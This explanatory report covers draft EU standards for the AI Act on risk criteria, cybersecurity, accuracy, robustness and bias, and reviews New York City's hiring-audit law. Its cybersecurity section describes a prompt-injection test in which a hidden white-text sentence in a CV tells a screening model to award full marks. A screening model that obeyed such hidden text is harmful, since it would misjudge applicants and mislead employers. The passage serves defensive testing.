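Assessors can also disagree about how severe the harm is. The draft of EN 18286 reproduces the definition that the committee was preparing for prEN 18228, under which the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends partly on how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk. A note adds that severity need not be a number. An assessor who found that most of the rejected applicants were women over 50 could therefore argue that a single limit on the average does not adequately reflect the risk,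 even if the average is low. A risk criterion also cannot permit unlawful discrimination.

The word "half" in the company's policy is much harder to challenge. A competitor could require only that its system do no worse than recruiters. The same data and steps would then give a residual limit of 6% and a test limit of 12%. Both companies would have a documented criterion based on evidence, but the competitor would accept twice as many lost applicants. The draft leaves it to the provider to judge how much harm is tolerable.

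Whether Firm B's 20% qualifies also depends on what "objective" means. If an objective criterion is one that two people would apply in the same way, the 20% qualifies, since anyone can see whether 15% is below 20%. If it is one that rests on evidence, Firm B has to show where the 20% came from, which may be hard. The draft's annex on objective evidence for setting criteria suggests the second reading, but the annex is informative, meaning that it gives guidance and imposes no requirements.

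Under the second reading, prEN 18228 would be a real improvement on ISO/IEC 42001 for the tester, because the software company would have to show an assessor how it got from the harm to the figure, and each factual step would be open to challenge. The first reading would add little except paperwork. National bodies can still ask for a clearer text in their comments, for example by proposing to move the substance of that annex into clause 4.4.

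Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds", but a note in the draft's definitions says only that a test report "may contain statistical analysis". Without such analysis, an assessor could not tell whether a system that wrongly rejected one of 20 qualified applicants (5%) had met the 6% limit only by chance.

### Cybersecurity and data quality

Two further drafts cover duties that are easier to express as checkable properties. One of them, prEN 18282, is on cybersecurity. The European Commission requires it to cover everything in Article 15(5) of the Act, which names attacks on training data and on ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The drafters must also take account of the Cyber Resilience Act and, where appropriate, of work by ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications.

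An applicant might attack the screening system by hiding a sentence in white text that instructs the model to award full marks. A tester can add such a sentence to 149 randomly chosen CVs from unqualified applicants and count how many get past the cut-off. If none does, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that this sentence works on fewer than 2% of similar CVs. The result can't be extended to new sentences, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. A useful cybersecurity standard would therefore need an up-to-date list of attacks to test, in addition to any pass rate.

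Draft prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of data, and prEN 18283 covers bias. In the earlier example, career changers made up 20% of real applicants but only 5% of the applications in the provider's data (50 of 1,000). A standard could specify a process, by requiring the provider to compare the two figures and record its reasons for accepting the difference. It could also specify a property, by setting the largest difference allowed or a minimum number of test cases for each group. The request requires the drafters to cover all elements of Article 10, and either approach would do that. If the standard specified only the process, however, the provider would still decide what counts as "sufficiently representative".

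### Where each standard stands

The numbering of the standards does not follow the ten areas of the Commission's request. The May 2026 draft on risk management refers to prEN 18229-1 as one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the Commission had listed as three areas. The table shows their status in early December 2026. All the standards were due by 31 August 2025.

| Area in the request | Standard | Draft or final | Dated steps |
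|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft | Sent out for comment in the version of May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Draft | Missed the 2025 deadline |
| Data: bias | prEN 18283 | Draft | Missed the 2025 deadline |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Still without a year of publication in May 2026 |
| Logging (international text) | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft | Agreed in committee by autumn 2025, with a ballot to follow |
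| Accuracy, robustness | Separate drafts | Draft | Missed the 2025 deadline |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft | Missed the 2025 deadline |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Final | Comments from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026; adopted 12 July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Not yet complete | Draft | Missed the 2025 deadline |

The committee approved the EN 18286 project in October 2024, and the standard took about eleven and a half months to go from the start of public comment to citation in the Official Journal. If prEN 18228 takes as long, it would be cited in spring 2027. The maker of the screening system would then have little more than half a year to apply it before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. A negative vote or a rewrite of the clause on criteria would shorten that time. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission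 may have to extend it again.

### Why the standards are late

The timetable was tight from the start. The European Commission first requested the standards more than a year before the Act entered into force, so the experts began work while its text was still changing. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission accepted that the subject was "technically complex and novel" and set a new deadline, but it adopted the revised request on 23 June 2025, only ten weeks before that deadline.

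The procedure is also slow by design. The European Commission describes standardisation as a private activity that is "market driven and consensus-based". Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advise on the law, but they do not write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts to catch faults that would prevent citation. The Commission regards the technical content as outside its powers as long as a standard meets the legal requirements.

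National bodies have twelve weeks to vote and comment on a draft. According to adamleonsmith, 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. Each round lets people outside the industry object to a clause and adds months to the process.

Critics doubt that these outsiders have much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the committee, but the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them, so the charge of dominance is hard to prove or disprove. Such dominance would matter for a clause like the one on acceptable risk, because companies that sell AI systems have an interest in setting their own limits, though the clause's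 wording may simply follow the precedent in medical devices.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the point and asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies the disclosure of harmonised standards. That ruling concerned finished standards, but the committee is deciding now, in the drafts, who sets the acceptable level of risk.

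## Accuracy and robustness

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list four choices that somebody has to make before a tester can check the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy": which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the limit. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. It would probably be high-risk under the Act, as a medical device that needs third-party assessment before sale.

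### Selecting a metric

Melanoma software can fail by missing a cancer or by flagging a harmless mole. Its *sensitivity*, called recall in machine learning, is the share of people with melanoma it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of people without melanoma it clears. Its *positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have melanoma. Its *accuracy*, in the statistical sense, is the share of all its answers that are right.

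Suppose 100,000 people have their moles checked and 200 of them have melanoma. The table compares a sensitive detector, a selective detector, and a program that always answers "no melanoma". The figures are illustrative.

| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Melanomas found | 190 | 140 | 0 |
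| Melanomas missed | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| False alarms | 9,980 | 998 | 0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 90.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.9% | 12.3% | Undefined |

The sensitive detector misses the fewest cancers but has the lowest accuracy. People without melanoma outnumber people with it by 499 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects how the software classifies people without melanoma.

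The sensitive detector finds 50 more melanomas than the selective one and raises 8,982 more false alarms, or about 180 for each extra melanoma. A false alarm means an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. One way to compare these harms is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The total harm is then 10U + 9,980 for the sensitive detector, 60U + 998 for the selective one and 200U for the program that always answers "no". The sensitive detector does the least harm if U is above about 180, the selective one if U is between about 7 and 180, and the program that always answers "no" if U is below about 7.

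Experiments cannot determine U, because it expresses how bad one harm is compared with another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using such a factor is ethically controversial, since it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital that buys either detector has accepted some weighting of the two harms, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

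Which errors matter most depends on how a system is used. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a filter that picks safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, even if it hides many harmless videos, while a shop may tolerate false alerts to catch most thieves.

The screening system's 85% is a sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how the system handles the 800 unsuitable applicants in the test. If the system lets 80 of them through, its specificity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 68% (170 of 250). The specification also needs to set a minimum specificity, to limit how many unsuitable applicants get through.

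### Balancing several metrics

Providers often merge several metrics into one score, and the formula they choose can decide which product looks best. On balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the sensitive detector scores 92.5%, the selective one 84.5% and the program that always answers "no" 50%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reverses the order of the two detectors, with 3.7% for the sensitive one and 20.9% for the selective one. Plain accuracy ranks the program that always answers "no" first, so each of the three providers could truthfully advertise a metric on which its product wins.

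Some formulas let the provider adjust the balance. The general F-score has a parameter, β, that gives recall more weight:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, which makes it hard for an outsider to reconstruct the value judgement behind it. In the melanoma example, a provider might set β to 2 to show that it takes missed cancers seriously. The selective detector, which misses 60 cancers, would still score 36.1%, against 8.7% for the sensitive detector. The sensitive detector scores higher only when β reaches about 11.

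Another common score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It does not depend on the cut-off above which the software raises the alarm, so the two detectors would have the same AUROC if they were the same model with different cut-offs. A provider that declares only AUROC has not disclosed how many melanomas its product misses.

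Reporting each metric separately makes the priorities easier to see. The breakdown in Annex IV covers groups of people but does not expressly cover different kinds of error. Even with separate reporting, the provider still has to choose among priorities, because it must set a limit for each metric, and a strict limit on one usually means a looser limit on another.

### Measuring on representative data

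A random sample of 10,000 people would contain only about 20 melanomas, so testers have good reason to collect extra melanoma cases. However, the extra cases make some metrics misleading. In a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, the sensitive detector's positive predictive value would be 90.5%, compared with 1.9% in the population. Its sensitivity and specificity would be the same in real use, as long as the test cases are as hard to judge as real ones.

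Medical data sets often contain several photographs of the same patient. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the test result may overstate how well the software handles new patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient, though this makes it harder to balance the test set by image properties, such as the camera used.

In stratified sampling, the developer keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Two sexes, five skin types, four age bands and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, so developers may match each characteristic separately instead. The test set can then have enough women and enough people with dark skin but hardly any women with dark skin.

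Even a well-chosen test set gives an uncertain result. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is bootstrapping, in which the tester draws many new test sets of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and calculates the metric for each. For a detector that found 190 of 200 melanomas, about 95% of the detection rates calculated this way would lie between 92% and 98%. If some patients contributed several photographs, the tester should redraw patients rather than photographs, or the range will be too narrow.

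### Setting the limit

A limit can be based on how well people do the same job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner notices something suspicious. Software that replaced the yearly examinations would have to do better than the dermatologists. If it only supported the general practitioners, a lower level of performance might be enough. The provider would still have to decide whether to compare the software with an average doctor or the best one, and whether it must outperform that doctor on every metric.

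The same software might need one limit when dermatologists use it and another when general practitioners do. Regulators have approved some medical devices after assessing them against limits set for one defined use.

For software that supports general practitioners, the four choices might lead to this property: *release 3.1, used on photographs that general practitioners take of adults' moles, flags at least 90% of people with melanoma and clears at least 85% of people without it, each at 95% confidence.* In a test with 200 melanoma patients, the software could miss at most 12. If it missed 13, it would fail despite finding 93.5%, because software with a true detection rate below 90% could too easily get that result by chance.

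### What a robustness test varies

Accuracy is measured under expected conditions, while robustness is how well performance holds up when those conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robustness" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes. For the melanoma software, sensitivity might need to stay stable despite dim light, slight blur or a different phone camera. For the screening system, decisions might need to stay the same despite spelling mistakes and poor scans.

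The changes that matter for robustness depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may hardly matter for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Software that analyzes CT scans may have to work across different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of the methods. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of it in December 2025, and ISO members have since voted on it.

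The draft of part 3 separates unusual conditions within a system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For speech recognition designed for the German of Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A test on Austrian speakers is still useful to a buyer in Vienna, even though the provider never promised the system would work there.

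### What statistical tests can establish

The draft's simplest method is to measure performance under normal conditions, measure it again under changed conditions, and report the drop. Another is to change each input and count how often the system fails to respond as it should. For example, a tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text and check whether the output stays the same.

These methods can give different results. Suppose a tester submits the CVs of 400 qualified applicants and the screening system passes 340, or 85%. The tester then adds typical scanning errors to the same CVs, and the system passes 328, or 82%. The pass rate has dropped by only three percentage points. But if 26 applicants who had passed now fail, and 14 who had failed now pass, the errors have changed the outcome for 40 people, or 10%. The system would exceed a 5% limit on changed outcomes but stay within a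 five-point limit on the drop in pass rate.

ISO requires the organisation to document the intended domain, test each kind of change separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations of changes. A detector may handle blur or dim light alone but fail when they occur together. After release, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and check the system against the same thresholds.

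The draft requires the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment but does not specify a value. The organisation should base the threshold on the task, the context and good practice. If it does not set one at the start of the project, it must do so during development "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A provider could therefore measure its system's performance before choosing the threshold. For two of the more mathematical methods, the draft advises using the scores only to compare models, so those scores alone cannot support a pass or fail.

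### What a proof can establish

A statistical test checks a sample of the possible changes, whereas a formal method aims to cover all of them at once. Part 2 of the series (ISO, 2023) describes three possible outcomes of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The usual property is local robustness. Let x be a photograph, written as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels, and let f(x) be the class that the network assigns to it. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance e, if

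f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale of 255, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² versions of the photograph. That figure has 1,466 digits, so it is impossible to test every version.

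Verification tools check a network's answer for every permitted change to its input by calculating with ranges. Suppose a network answers "harmless" whenever 2a − b is positive, and the permitted changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the answer is always "harmless". In a real network, the tool carries such ranges through each layer. The ranges often become too wide to give a definite answer, so the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

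A proof of this kind applies to only one photograph. As ISO (2022) noted in the draft of part 2, the guarantee does not extend to other samples. A tester who wants to make a claim about patients in general must therefore repeat the proof for a representative set of photographs, so the claim again depends on sampling.

Real changes also tend to be large when measured pixel by pixel. If someone tilts the camera slightly, the edge of a mole moves, and some pixels turn from dark to light. A proof that allows each pixel to change by only one step doesn't cover this. A tool can check small rotations as a separate property, but only if someone thinks to include them. The task is even harder for CVs, because there is no obvious numerical distance between two descriptions of the same job.

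### How large a system the tools can handle

An annual competition tests the leading verification tools on a common set of tasks. The 2026 round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Size | What the tools had to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | Ten safety properties over ranges of flight conditions |
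| Sentence classifiers | 128 units in the hidden layer | That reworded sentences keep their class |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers | That the class survives a change of one step in 255 to every pixel value |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | That the class survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The tools can fail on tasks that are on the list. One of the competing teams proposed the vision transformers and kept them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify. These small networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. One set of tasks on indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

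Language models are even further beyond what the tools can verify. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG16. In the sentence task, a separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes this list as input. A proof about a CV-screening system built the same way would not cover the language model that processes the CV.

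Proofs also take a lot of computing time, even for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but for only 66.0% could a leading tool prove that the classification was both correct and stable against pixel changes of up to 2/255. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so some of the unproven classifications may be stable.

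An assessor also has to trust the tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check, and the competition accepts one unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues include tasks with known answers to expose faulty tools, and they deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a correct one. They also point out that many tools analyze networks as if their arithmetic were exact, while computers round their results, so borderline cases can change with the software that runs the network.

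Formal methods are most useful for small components whose inputs have a clear meaning. If a screening system used a small network to combine years of experience with test scores, a tool might prove that a higher test score never lowers an applicant's rank. If the system also used a language model to read CVs, a tester would have to rely on statistics for that part.

### Legal ambiguities in Article 15

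The legal duty a test serves depends on the cause of the failure it examines. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats accidental causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, as does ISO in the draft of part 3. The robustness duty applies when a poor scan garbles a CV and the system misjudges it, and the cybersecurity duty applies when an applicant hides an instruction in white text on the CV, although a tester might examine both in the same session.

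The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 adds to the confusion because its definition of a cyberthreat includes accidents. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, systems with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act are presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The certificate probably does not cover accidental failures, since Article 42 mentions only cybersecurity, but a provider might argue that it does, and Nolte and colleagues are right that the two definitions conflict.

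They identify three further problems:

- The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A model may handle every CV correctly and the system still fail because its file reader drops the right-hand column of a two-column layout.
- Article 15 requires accuracy but does not explain its role in measuring robustness. The program that always answers "no melanoma" never changes its answer, so it is perfectly stable and also useless. A robustness test therefore needs an accuracy requirement beside it.
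- Systems must perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither term. If the screening system's sensitivity slips from 85% to 82% over two years, an authority cannot tell from the text whether the provider has broken the law.

### The draft standards and the missing benchmarks

The European standards are supposed to resolve such questions, but the parts on accuracy and robustness have recently gone back to an early stage. The committee first covered both in a joint draft, prEN 18229-2. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. *AI trustworthiness framework* from Germany's institute, DIN, now lists separate projects for accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5), both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a standard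 on transparency.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took two years from project approval to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the new standards in August 2028, eight months after the duties for Annex III systems begin. The committee may be faster if it can reuse the joint draft.

According to its scope, the joint draft would contain "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. The new accuracy standard is likely to be just as general, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as "not specific to any particular sector". It could require the melanoma software's provider to justify its choice of metric, but a limit for melanoma would not belong in it.

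Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular fields beneath the general ones, along with a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that providers could extend. A first step is prEN 18281, a draft standard on systems that interpret images, which ISS opened for public comment in March 2026. According to CEN, it sets requirements for implementing metrics and gives guidance on selecting them. Two laboratories that chose the same metric for a melanoma detector should then calculate it in the same way.

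Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which were also supposed to help. Recital 74, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, mentions cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. The Commission's research arm published six studies on methods and benchmarks in 2025, but they concern the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*).

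For now, providers have to work from guides and checklists. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a robustness guide that is not legally binding and refers readers to the old joint draft. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for recruitment software, with questions about whether providers have looked for EU-approved benchmarks and which "numerical threshold" corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. The provider of the screening system would have to set that threshold itself.

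## Bias

Software can meet all its provider's accuracy thresholds and still treat one group of people worse than another. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". The provider must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them.

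The AI Act defines neither bias nor discrimination, as Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law. EU equality law protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, so a provider knows roughly which groups to compare. But Article 10 doesn't specify whether combinations, such as women over 50, need separate figures. As with accuracy, the Act doesn't specify which measure to use or what limit to set.

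The duty applies to data, but applicants are affected by the system's output. Mittelstadt gives the example of a screening system that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance. It would disadvantage people who took parental leave, even if the data set had equal numbers of men and women. To find such a bias, a tester has to look at whom the system selects.

### Three measures of fairness

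Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for jobs through the screening system. Group A has 800 qualified applicants, and Group B has 500. In both groups, the system passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 800 | 500 |
| Qualified and selected | 720 | 450 |
| Unqualified and selected | 40 | 100 |
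| Selected in total | 760 | 550 |
| Selection rate | 76% | 55% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 95% | 82% |

The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Here it is 55/76, or 0.72, and a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups are selected at the same rate. *Equal error rates* require the system to reject the same share of qualified applicants in each group and to select the same share of unqualified ones. *Equal predictive value* requires the same share of selected applicants to be qualified in each group.

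The system has equal error rates but fails the other two tests. Its provider can truthfully tell a qualified applicant that belonging to Group B made no difference to the outcome, but an equality campaigner can point out that Group B gets 210 fewer interviews. Among the people interviewed, 18% from Group B are unqualified, compared with 5% from Group A, so the employer may start to distrust Group B's applications.

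### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, t the share of qualified applicants whom the system passes, and f the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes. Among the people it selects, the ratio of qualified to unqualified is

p / (1 − p) × t / f

Among the applicants the system lets through, Group A has 4 × 4.5 = 18 qualified people for each unqualified one, and Group B has 1 × 4.5 = 4.5. Equal error rates mean t and f are the same for both groups, so if p differs, the predictive value must differ too. The only useful exception is a system that lets no unqualified applicant through.

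Alexandra Chouldechova derived this kind of conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which examined software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions:

- among people with a score of 70%, 70% are qualified, whichever group they belong to, and the same holds for every other score;
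- qualified people have the same average score in each group;
- unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the system predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close only if one of those situations nearly holds.

The selection rate is f + p(t − f). If two groups have the same t and f but different p, their selection rates are equal only when t equals f, which means that the system cannot tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A perfect system would select 800 people from Group A and 500 from Group B, a ratio of 0.63, which is lower than the flawed system's 0.72.

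Correcting one measure can therefore make another worse. To equalise predictive value, the provider could have the system select only 5% of Group B's unqualified applicants. The system would then select 475 people from Group B, of whom 95% would be qualified, but the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.63. To raise the ratio from its original level to 0.8 instead, the system would have to select 58 more people from Group B or 73 fewer from Group A than it originally did. If the 73 had the same proportion of qualified people as everyone selected from Group A, about 69 of them would be qualified, and no one else in Group B would get an interview as a result.

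### Choosing a measure for hiring

Researchers have developed hundreds of fairness measures, and Mittelstadt's guide suggests choosing among them by the harm at stake and the quality of the evidence. In cancer screening, it makes sense to compare how often a system misses sick patients in different groups, because a missed case does the most damage and later examinations can establish who was ill. For hiring, the guide recommends equal selection rates, because past decisions may reflect prejudice and there is no agreed record of who was qualified.

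In the two-group example, mistakes in that record could make the error rates look equal when they are not. Suppose recruiters wrongly labelled 100 qualified people in Group B as unqualified, and the system passed 20 of them, the same rate as for other applicants labelled unqualified. Group B then has 600 qualified applicants, of whom the system passed 470, or 78%, compared with 90% in Group A.

Equal selection rates avoid this problem but don't account for real differences between applicants. If a hospital needs licensed nurses, and a larger share of one group's applicants hold a licence, a sound system should select that group at a higher rate. Error rates are the better measure there, because anyone can check a licence. Most office jobs have no such check, so it is better to report all three measures. All three also require yes-or-no decisions, so testers of systems that write free text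 have to use proxies.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal guidelines set both a measure and a limit for adverse impact. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The screening system's ratio of 0.72 is below the 0.8 limit.

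The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of US employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", so failing it does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. An employer can still defend the selection procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the two-group example, the employer would point out that the system treats equally qualified people alike.

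The rule also has technical weaknesses. A lottery with large groups of applicants would pass it, because it selects about the same share of each group, whether or not they can do the job. In small samples, chance alone often produces a failure. If a system selected each applicant with a probability of one half, regardless of group, the ratio of selection rates would fall below 0.8 in 56% of tests with ten people in each group. With 1,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen. The 95% range for the ratio of 0.72 is about 0.68 to 0.77, so chance does not plausibly explain that shortfall.

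The rule's official status is now uncertain. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other federal agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The EEOC's enforcement plan also prioritizes intentional unequal treatment over statistical disparities, according to *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

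### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City uses the same measure but sets no limit. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Mayuga (2025), then the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, described this requirement to the city council in *Oversight Hearing on the Impact of Automation*. An independent auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

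An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.72 can publish the figure and keep using the system, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. The resulting rates can differ greatly from the rates at which an employer selects people. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them come from one group and six from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

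The law also lets employers largely decide whether it applies to them, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The paper does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no such tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have sent notices by email or posted the audit where the students did not find it. The title refers to this inability to tell compliance from non-compliance.

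Employers may also have had reasons not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence. This could explain why 96% of the 386 ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, as Gerchick and colleagues recount. The figure covers only the employers that chose to publish and may not represent the rest.

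Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier 96%, because each report contains many ratios. If an audit has 30 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 71%.

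The city's rules define the measure, but auditors did not always calculate it the same way. A group's rate divided by the highest rate cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The data varied even more. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring. They also allow artificial test data where real data are too scarce, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so those audits contain no information about the tool.

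Missing information was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, its true rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

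Suppose a tool selected 650 of 1,000 applicants known to belong to one group and 550 of 1,000 known to belong to another, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.85. If there are 200 more applicants whose group is unknown, the second group's true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.71 to 0.96. The lower figures assume that all 200 belong to the second group and that the tool rejected them, and the higher figures assume that it selected them all.

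By this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even so, an audit with much missing data cannot support a claim that the tool is unbiased. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even though most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

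### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to the city's complaint line and re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the city had already checked. They found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the responsible department.

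Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, stands to gain from stricter enforcement because it sells these bias audits. It conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The city and the Comptroller read the same documents, but the city found one problem and the Comptroller found 17. This does not prove that 17 companies broke the law, because the Comptroller called the violations potential and one company may account for several. The city had not used its own workbook for such checks or consulted its technology office.

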